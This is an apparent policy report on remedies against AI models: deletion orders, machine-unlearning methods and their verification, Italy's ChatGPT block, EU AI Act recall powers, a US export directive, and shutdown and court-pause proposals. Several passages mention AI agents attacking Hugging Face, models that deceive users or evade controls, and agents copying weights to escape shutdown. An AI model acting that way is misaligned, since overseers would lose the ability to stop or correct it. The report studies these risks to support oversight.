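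The FTC has ordered deletion only about ten times, so the effect on other companies would matter most. Their lawyers did notice the remedy. Weil wrote to clients about it after Everalbum, and Mintz did so after Rite Aid. After the Alexa settlement, WilmerHale warned AI companies that the FTC treats compliance with privacy law as a prerequisite for developing models. But these warnings don't show that companies changed what they collect, and the cases offer no before-and-after comparison of how other developers obtained their data. The size of any deterrent effect is therefore unknown.

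A company that takes the warning seriously can respond by collecting data lawfully, as the FTC wants, or by keeping poor records of which data went into which model. The order against Ring covers only models that the company could reasonably identify as built from the tainted videos, so the less a developer records about its training data, the fewer of its models such an order would cover.

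## Whether training can be undone and deletion checked

The FTC made Everalbum delete its models as well as its photos because deleting training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. A developer that wants to keep its model can try to remove the data's influence from it. The methods vary enormously in how much computation they need, and those that need the least have done badly in recent tests.

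### Why the influence stays in the weights

Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, measures how far off the model's predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The finished model runs without the examples, so deleting them doesn't change its weights.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why nobody can simply subtract one example's contribution from a trained model. Each training step builds on earlier ones, so an example from early in training affects everything that follows. The program also picks its batches at random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find a record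 and delete it without touching the rest.

Because of this randomness, Bourtoule and colleagues define success in terms of probabilities. If *D* is the rest of the data and *x* is the item to remove, unlearning works when

**Unlearn(Train(D + x), x) has the same distribution as Train(D)**

In other words, the developer must be exactly as likely to end up with any given model as if it had never used *x*.

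Even then, the model may produce something very like *x*. For example, Bogen and colleagues write that a developer could take every copyrighted picture of Spiderman out of the training data and still have a model that draws him, because models generalize from other material. They therefore distinguish removing the data's influence on the weights from suppressing what the model produces. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman only suppresses them. A court that orders "unlearning" needs to specify whether it wants removal or suppression.

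### The options

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) classifies the methods by when the developer has to act and how firm the guarantee is. Its four authors worked for Amazon, whose subsidiary Ring received a deletion order the same year.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, after the problem appears | The remaining data | A new model | An entire training run | The removed items have no influence |
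| Sharded training, set up in advance | Data split into separate parts | Many smaller models that vote on each answer | Lower accuracy, plus retraining of the affected parts | The removed items have no influence |
| Differential privacy, built into training | All the data, with random noise added during training | One model | Much lower quality | A mathematical limit on any single item's influence |
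| Dataset emulation, before the final training | Synthetic data from a model that learned from the original data | A second model that never sees the original data | Much lower accuracy | No direct use of the original items |
| Approximate unlearning, after the problem appears | The trained model, the items to remove and a sample of data to keep | An altered model | A small fraction of a training run | None that anyone can prove for a large model |

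Full retraining is the easiest method to understand. The developer removes the items from the dataset and trains the model again from scratch, so the items cannot affect the new weights. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because of the Spiderman problem. The developer has to pay for the computing, and Achille and colleagues point out that even a small change to the training process can make the new model behave differently enough to break software that customers built around the old one.

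### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) to avoid retraining everything when data is deleted. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between them. When a user asks a question, all the models answer and the system takes a vote or an average. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

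Suppose the developer has to remove *K* items scattered at random. Each item misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so all *K* miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

**1 − (1 − 1/S)^K**

| Items to remove | Share to retrain with 20 shards | Share to retrain with 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
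| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Sharding thus works well when a person wants one photo removed, but it hardly helps after mass scraping. Clarifai had 3 million OkCupid photos. If it had distributed them at random, it would have needed more than 4 million shards to be able to delete them all by retraining only half the shards, and a model trained on so small a shard would be nearly useless.

Using more shards also lowers accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues found that, even on simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. They reduced retraining further by feeding in each shard's data in slices and saving the model before each new slice, so they could restart from the last clean copy. For a single request, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest the same kind of rollback for unlawful data.

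With the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing 8 items from a set of purchase records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and removing 18 items from a set of house-number photos was 2.45 times as fast. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 categories. Removing 39 items was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photos whose right label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. In general, the speed gains disappeared once the number of removal requests reached about three times the number of shards.

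Starting from a model already trained on public data restored most of the accuracy. But that starting model is not sharded, so this helps only if all of its data was lawful. Developers also have to choose sharding before training begins, because they cannot shard a single network already trained on all the data.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exact guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without looking at the published model. In practice, many people will ask for deletion because they saw the model output their own data. As a fix, the paper proposes choosing the shards independently of one another and accepting a more limited guarantee.

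Sharding is most promising for data that a developer may have to give up all at once. Achille and colleagues give the example of a time-limited license. If the developer keeps all the licensed material in one shard, it can drop that shard when the license ends, with almost no extra work. However, a model trained on a shard with only one kind of material tends to be weak and biased. A developer could also keep legally doubtful sources in a separate shard, but its lawyers may not want a record of which sources it doubted.

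### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance what a model can learn from any one item. At each step, the training program caps every example's effect on the weights and adds random noise, so that the model mostly picks up what many examples have in common. The strength of the guarantee depends on two numbers, ε and δ. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one item, and any set *M* of possible models,

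**P(Train(D) is in M) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D′) is in M) + δ**

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that a single passage has less influence on the model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for Google's model of the same name, which has 1 billion weights. Suppose an investigator tests whether Google trained the model on a particular passage and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If Google did use the passage, the test would detect it at most e² × 5%, or about 37%, of the time, according to a formula from Achille and colleagues.

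The guarantee seems to hold in practice. The Google team gave the model the openings of about a million passages from its training data and detected no case where it continued with the original text. Every earlier Gemma model they compared had reproduced some of its training text.

Training for privacy made the model much less capable. VaultGemma got 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. A frontier developer would not accept that loss voluntarily. VaultGemma was the largest openly released model trained this way.

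The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of items. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which is about the length of a newspaper article. For two sequences, the exponent doubles and the investigator's ceiling becomes e⁴ × 5%, or 273%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. A newspaper with a million articles in the training data gets almost no protection from the guarantee.

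Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of deletion because it leaves each item with a small influence on the model. Removing that influence entirely would require an ε of zero, at which the model could not learn anything. An order like Everalbum's, which covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, would still apply to a differentially private model. Regulators could more sensibly require differential privacy before training, for example for small models that handle medical records.

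Dataset emulation, the other method that works in advance, currently looks less useful. In a test by Achille and colleagues, a model trained on synthetic pictures classified flowers correctly 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on real pictures. Synthetic data has improved since 2023, but a court might well decide that a model trained on it still derives from the original data.

### Approximate unlearning

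Most recent research on language models concerns approximate unlearning, because it is the only way to treat an existing large model without a lot of computation. Typically, the developer trains the model a little further so that it gets worse on the items to remove, while using a sample of other data to preserve its other abilities. Achille and colleagues note that mathematical estimates of how much influence the removed data still has become unreliable for large networks. The developer therefore has to test the altered model and hope that the tests would reveal any remaining influence.

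Some methods called unlearning don't change the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights still has the information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that only rewrite the user's question or adjust how the system picks its words.

Hu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods that do change the weights. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model until it had memorized these details. They then unlearned some of them and checked what an auditor with full access to the model could recover. One model seemed to have lost the postcodes, typically answering direct questions about them with nonsense, but the auditor recovered up to 97% of them.

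That is the worst case for one method and one kind of data. The researchers deliberately trained the model on every detail repeatedly, whereas a real model may have seen a person's address only once. But they also used simple recovery techniques and regard their results as an underestimate. The main lesson for a regulator is that asking the model questions is a poor way to check whether unlearning has worked.

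In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how easily removed knowledge returns. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, trained small models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed 13 million tokens of further training to reach ordinary performance on biology, compared with 85 million for a model that had never seen the articles classified as biology. Unlearning had evidently left much of the knowledge in place.

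In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap with models of 6.9 billion weights. They screened out biology texts that could be relevant to weapons and trained new models on the rest. The new models still resisted relearning the subject after 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times as long as models altered only after training. They also did as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that undid existing protections with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

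Unlearning can also remove too much. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning substantially damaged knowledge close to the target, and that standard tests had missed the damage. A model that has unlearned dangerous virology might give a medical student wrong answers about ordinary viruses. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, raise the opposite worry that a concept unlearned in English may survive in other languages. They list evaluating unlearning as an unsolved problem.

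These problems were still unsolved in 2026. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), most methods still trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone is not enough when it is part of a larger system. An AI agent may keep the same information in a memory file or find it with a search tool, and a later update may put it back into the weights. A court that accepts unlearning as a milder substitute for deletion should therefore expect it only to suppress the information. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address, but it won't satisfy an order to remove the data's influence.

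### Copies and descendants

Deleting the whole model avoids these difficulties if the developer really deletes it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) assumes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have numerous copies of each model internally. Utsunomiya and colleagues mention that versions the developer derived from the model may also remain. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from a particular server but can hardly prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

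A developer can also pass on what a model has learned without copying it. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a new purpose, or distill it, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. The distilled model acquires many of the same abilities without being trained on the original data. Everalbum's 90-day deadline would have been long enough to distill a small model, and lawyers could argue about whether the order also covered a model trained only on another model's output.

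*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a rule for such cases, based on the "poisonous tree" doctrine in criminal law, which Lee compares to data-based deletion. A copyright owner would first have to show that the original model infringed and that the new one principally derives from it, for example through distillation, merging or heavy use of its synthetic data. The developer would then have to produce evidence of the new model's lineage. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, which the order against Ring discouraged. But the copyright owner would still have to make the first showing from outside the company.

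O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that once a model's weights are available for download, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. A deletion order can make the developer take down its own download page, and perhaps reach the main hosting sites, but people who already have the model can keep running and modifying it.

### Who checks

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, sees a lot of promise in deletion as a remedy for AI, because the danger lies in weights and their derivatives more than in anything a person does. He considers verification the central difficulty. An outsider cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, and further training can make a model derived from it hard to recognize. He notes that the FTC's orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid both relied on the companies' own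 sworn statements. He thinks an agency could develop the capacity to verify deletion through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise.

A sworn statement of deletion gives some assurance, because the person who signs it risks prosecution for perjury, and keeping a secret copy of a large model in use would probably take several engineers, any of whom could report it. The threat of prosecution works best when the company has to sell the model to profit from it, since customers and competitors may recognize the model. But a frontier developer can also profit from using a model internally, to write code or generate training data for its next model, and no outsider would see that use.

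Researchers have proposed technical proofs to replace trust in the company. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes one approach, which compares the altered model with a reference model that never saw the data. The altered model passes if the difference is small enough. But somebody has to train the reference model, which takes much of the work that unlearning was meant to avoid. Weights alone can't prove deletion either because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, training on different data can produce the same weights, and training on the same data can produce different ones.

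Other methods test the model's behavior on specially chosen examples or replay the training step by step. According to *ZK-APEX* (2025), a dishonest company can get around the behavioral tests, and replaying the training requires a lot of computing power. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets it show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Generating these proofs is still slow and uses a lot of memory, even for models much smaller than the frontier ones.

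Even if the cost fell and a developer could prove that it had correctly produced a clean model, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that there would still be no mechanism to show that customers are using that model. The proof would also not show whether the old weights still exist, since a company can run a calculation on a file and keep the file. Someone would have to look for copies by conventional means, such as storage logs, interviews and unannounced inspections, and even a thorough search would only make hidden copies less likely.

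### Deleting a dangerous capability

Everything so far assumes that the regulator can list the items to remove, which is harder when the target is a dangerous capability. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but cannot pick out a general concept such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which the model may have pieced together from many harmless sources.

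The best available answer is to train a new model on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute for filtering, although their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents. They found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The developer would therefore need other safeguards too, and none that the team tested withstood every attack.

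Shilov and colleagues tried a method to make knowledge easier to remove after training. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, arranged the training so that texts labeled as biology changed only that part, and then set the reserved weights to zero. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, about seven times as many as after ordinary unlearning and the same as after the strictest filtering. The method slowed training for general knowledge by 6%. Regulators might like it because a developer could prepare a removable section for each risky subject. But the largest model in the study had 254 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and the developer could keep a copy of the model from before the removal.

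Biology is probably an easy case, because most users don't need detailed virology. Hacking skill is much harder to separate from what customers pay for. Hu and colleagues observe that knowledge of how to conduct a cyberattack is deeply intertwined with general knowledge of cybersecurity. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of what it needs to exploit one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been hard to make harmless by deleting documents.

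A regulator could order the whole model deleted instead. But the company would keep its data, code and staff, and could train another model with much the same abilities. It would lose some months and have to pay for another training run, while other developers caught up. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that openly released models were only six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. To gain more than a delay, the regulator would have to restrict what the company trains next, and most of the protection would then come from that restriction.

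Deletion makes more sense when the danger is specific to one model. If a mistake in training produced a model that deceives its users or evades its controls, the developer could fix it and train a replacement that might not share the fault. Destroying the old weights would then prevent theft and stop the company's staff from putting them back into use. The developer would probably want to keep a copy to study what went wrong, and safety researchers might agree, so a regulator would have to decide whether locking the weights away is safe enough.

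## Orders that suspend, restrict or recall a model

A regulator can order a developer to stop offering a model until the developer fixes the problem. If the regulator turns out to be wrong, the developer has lost some weeks of business but still has the weights. If the regulator had ordered the developer to destroy the model, the developer would have lost the training run.

The EU AI Act provides for restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market, and recalling it from those who already have it. A recall is practically impossible once people have downloaded the model, but it is almost the same as a withdrawal if the model runs only on its developer's servers, because customers lose the model as soon as the developer stops answering their requests.

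Governments have already forced leading AI products offline. Italy did so with ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States did so with two Anthropic models in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each complied within about two days, whereas Cambridge Analytica had ten days to delete its models.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante used its GDPR power to limit processing temporarily, and an emergency procedure that lets its president act first and get the board's approval later. OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' personal data, so it blocked users there and refunded subscribers.

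The Garante complained that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and ran a chatbot that made false statements about real people. It also objected that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. On April 11 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the block, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month.

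| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI had done by April 28 |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it processes their data | Published a notice and put links to its privacy policy on the sign-up and welcome-back pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Claimed a "legitimate interest" in training instead |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Opened an online form to everyone in Europe, including non-users |
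| Let people correct or erase false statements about them | Offered erasure, but said correction was technically impossible for the time being |
| Ask users their age | Made returning Italian users confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and asked new users for a date of birth |

The Garante also asked for a plan for real age checks and for a public information campaign, which later led to a separate dispute and a fine. The Garante lifted the block on April 28. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, OpenAI also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe.

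This case provides some of the clearest evidence on remedies. OpenAI had run ChatGPT for four months without an age check, and within four weeks of the order it had made changes that matched the regulator's list. It might have made some of them anyway, because privacy authorities elsewhere in Europe were starting to ask similar questions, but probably not by April 28.

The block did much less for safety. OpenAI changed its notices, forms and sign-up page, but the Garante did not ask it to retrain the model or test it for dangerous capabilities. People in Italy could also still use the model through PizzaGPT, a substitute that an Italian developer soon built on OpenAI's interface for programmers.

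### What the block did to Italian programmers

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, saw that the block had created a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

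**effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)**

Suppose Italian programmers' output fell from 10 units a day to 6, while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 9. The block can't have caused the 1-unit decline elsewhere, so the method subtracts it from Italy's 4-unit decline and attributes the remaining 3 units to the block. This works only if Italian output would otherwise have changed by the same amount as output elsewhere.

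Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. To find out why, they looked at daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had tracked Italy's before the block. Italians' use of tools for getting around the block rose significantly. The economists concluded that people adapted quickly but lost some working time doing so.

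A 50% drop is surprisingly large for the loss of a four-month-old chatbot, and a later version of the study found mixed effects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The later version deserves more weight because it covers over four times as many programmers, and it leaves the block's average effect on productivity much less certain.

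The finding on circumvention matters more for frontier models. Office workers who wanted help with their code got around a national block within days, and a criminal planning a cyberattack has a stronger motive and probably more skill. A block in one country therefore offers little protection against deliberate misuse. It works better as pressure on the company, which loses that country's market until it meets the regulator's conditions.

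### Article 93 of the AI Act

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had to use privacy law in 2023 because the AI Act was not yet in force. The Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to order providers of general-purpose models to restrict or recall them.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents about the model |
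| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it, including its source code |
| Structured dialogue | 93(2) | Discuss the problem with the provider before requesting any measure |
| Binding commitments | 93(3) | Accept the provider's own plan for reducing a systemic risk, make it binding, and close the matter |
| Measures | 93(1) | Require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
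| Fine | 101 | Fine a provider that breaks its duties, refuses access or ignores a measure |

The Commission can skip some steps. It can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The dialogue is also optional under the Act, although Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, expects one before most orders.

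The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this lets the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it would need to order a new safeguard. A court would be unlikely to accept that, since EU law requires regulators to choose the mildest measure that works. In practice, the Commission will almost certainly need a solid evaluation before ordering any of these measures.

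The European Commission has few people to carry out such an order. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator when the powers took effect on August 2. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can bring in outside experts, and it has some help from other EU bodies. Cornelißen reports that by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

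On September 11, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked whether the AI Act gave the Commission any means to respond. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also said providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have taken any measures under Article 93, although the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information.

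An unused power may still influence companies. Binding commitments appeal to a provider that expects a worse outcome, much as consent orders do in the United States. But providers will take the threat seriously only if they believe the Commission could complete an evaluation and defend it in court, and it has not yet done either.

If a quarter of Anthropic's $185 million in daily revenue came from the EU, an order to leave the EU market would cost the company about $46 million a day. After 33 days, it would have lost more than the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2027. The loss would end once the company fixed the problem, so an order gives it a reason to act quickly, which a fine for past conduct does not.

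The Commission can fine a provider that defies the order, but only up to the same ceiling of 3% of turnover. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't include a daily penalty for continued defiance. In this example, defiance would be cheaper than a suspension of more than a month, unless the Commission fined the company again. A large company would probably obey anyway, because its European customers would not want to depend on an unlawful product.

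Article 93 also applies only to models on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, so the attack on Hugging Face, which came from experimental models inside OpenAI, is a difficult case for the Commission. The Commission could hardly recall models that OpenAI had never released, but it could argue that a released model has the same fault or that the company's general risk management is inadequate.

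### The US directive of June 2026

The United States had no equivalent of Article 93, but it took a frontier model offline first. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive to prevent foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the same day that the company had complied by taking both offline.

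Mythos 5 was the more capable of the two, and Anthropic had already restricted access to it over cybersecurity fears. Fable 5 was a limited version that the company had released widely that week. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the directive did not specify the concerns.

The legal basis was export control law, which mostly covers goods and technology leaving the country but also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not easily tell its American users from its foreign ones, which is presumably why it blocked everyone.

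It is debatable whether the law applies to a model on a company's own servers. The Commerce Department had advised in earlier cases that a company does not export software merely by letting foreign customers run it remotely, and Anthropic's customers never received the weights. But the directive would have been hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of federal agencies. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and worked with the government instead.

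The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The directive had lasted 18 days.

People with very different views on AI regulation criticized the process. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory procedure "grounded in technical facts". Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both generally favor light regulation, feared that companies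 would hold back new models if the government could impose export controls at any time without explanation. "The US government should not hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head," they wrote, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026).

Chilson and Thierer rightly object to the missing reasons. When the Garante published its conditions, every other chatbot company could read them and check its own sign-up page. Other developers can't tell what to fix from a directive that states no concern. They may respond by releasing models later or to fewer people, which is an advantage only if the models are dangerous to release. They could also keep training and using the same models internally.

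Nationality is also a poor measure of danger. Restricting access by nationality makes sense if the worry is that a foreign government will use a model for espionage. But an American criminal can misuse a model too, and an agent that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whoever gave it the task. The June directive reduced those risks only because Anthropic could not comply with it more narrowly.

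Even so, the episode showed that a government can get a frontier model off the market in an afternoon if the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer cooperates. By October the administration had a broader framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear even which models it covers.

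### California's shutdown proposals

In an executive order signed on September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked experts to consider whether developers should have to build an emergency shutoff. The order did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). It revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

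*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and technical ways to regulate AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The resulting report came out on November 18, two days after California sued OpenAI.

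The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a report recommending that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use the shutdown power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down.

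None of this was law in early December. Legislators could introduce new bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". A proposed ballot initiative goes further in some respects. Under it, a new commission could delay expansions of an AI system's capabilities in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

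Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the report describes a system with several layers of intervention, rather than the single button that the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Layers are useful because switching off a model used by millions of people and thousands of businesses could interrupt hospitals and banks as well as the agent that is causing trouble. An official who has only that option will hesitate to use it, perhaps until too late. Shutting down one agent or one customer's account causes little enough disruption that an official can do it on suspicion.

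Shutting down a model is usually technically simple. An AI agent may be working on computers all over the internet, but the model that controls it runs in the developer's or a cloud provider's data centers. Stopping those machines stops the agent. Ordinary software that the agent has installed elsewhere will keep running, so someone would still have to find and remove it. A shutdown fails if the agent or a thief has copied the weights to a machine that the developer doesn't control.

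In a letter to Newsom dated October 15, Anthropic warned that requiring kill switches for entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance" (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). The company preferred narrower steps, such as disabling a single agent or cutting off one customer. This preference suits Anthropic's interests, since it would bear the cost of a full shutdown, but the argument is sound. It supports adding finer controls but does not count against also having a full kill switch. Anthropic agreed that every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly.

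The harder problem is knowing when to shut off a model. OpenAI learned of the July attack only from Hugging Face, so a state that relied on the developer to report trouble would have learned of it even later. This is presumably why the California report also recommends much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A power that applies only when a company refuses to act does not help when the company does not know it needs to act.

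### Pauses by court order

In the same letter, Anthropic proposed that courts be able to pause a model before it causes harm. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the details from Politico. Outside evaluators would send their findings to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene if they saw a near-term catastrophic danger. The judge could then halt the model's release, the company's own use of it, or any further development. Anthropic has also circulated a similar draft federal bill, in which the Commerce Department would make the request.

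In recommendations sent to Newsom on October 20, OpenAI backed shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Under its approach, developers would have to be able to stop a model, but they would mostly decide for themselves whether to stop one before release.

Members of Congress have made proposals too. The table compares them by who would decide.

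| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What the order could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House, July | Federal officials | The operation of models that endanger human life or the economy | Proposed |
| Bipartisan Senate discussions, September | The federal government; the company could then challenge the decision in court | The release of models the government considers unsafe | No progress reported since the pre-election break |
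| Anthropic's letter, October | A court, at the attorney general's request | Release, use inside the company, or further development | Proposal to California |
| California's expert report, November | State officials, when a company refuses to act | The operation of a dangerous model | Recommendation |

The Senate proposal and Anthropic's differ mainly in who has to go to court. The Senate proposal would let an agency block a release on its own authority, so the model would stay off the market while the company sued. Under Anthropic's, the government would need a judge's permission first, and the model would stay available until the government had made its case. Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable, since it had received an unexplained directive in June. A judge would have to hear the government's reasons and explain the ruling, which would answer much of the criticism of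 that directive.

Courts can also act quickly. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, in some cases before hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, which should give evaluators enough time to present their findings at a proper hearing.

The standard of proof is a bigger obstacle than speed. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and naval sonar, the Supreme Court held that someone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, and that a mere possibility is not enough. But the case for pausing a frontier model will often rest on a small chance of an enormous harm. On economic grounds alone, a pause is worthwhile if

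**q × r × H > C**

where *q* is the chance of a catastrophe if the model stays in use, *r* is the share of that chance the pause removes, *H* is the cost of the catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the pause.

Suppose a court stops all of Anthropic's business for 14 days. At $185 million a day, the lost revenue is about $2.6 billion, which is a very rough stand-in for the cost to society. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the pause would remove the whole risk, the pause is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe, *q*, is above 0.26%. If the pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, *q* has to be above 2.6%. In either case, a judge who requires the harm to be likely will refuse to order pauses that are well worth their cost.

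A legislature could solve this by writing a lower threshold into the statute. Anthropic's wording, which Stanciuc summarizes as "near-term risk of catastrophic harm," sets no minimum level of risk, and the outcome of most cases would depend on that level. But if the threshold were very low, an attorney general who disliked a company could nearly always find an expert to say that the risk was above it, because evaluators can't measure a probability of 0.26% with any precision.

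### What a pause buys

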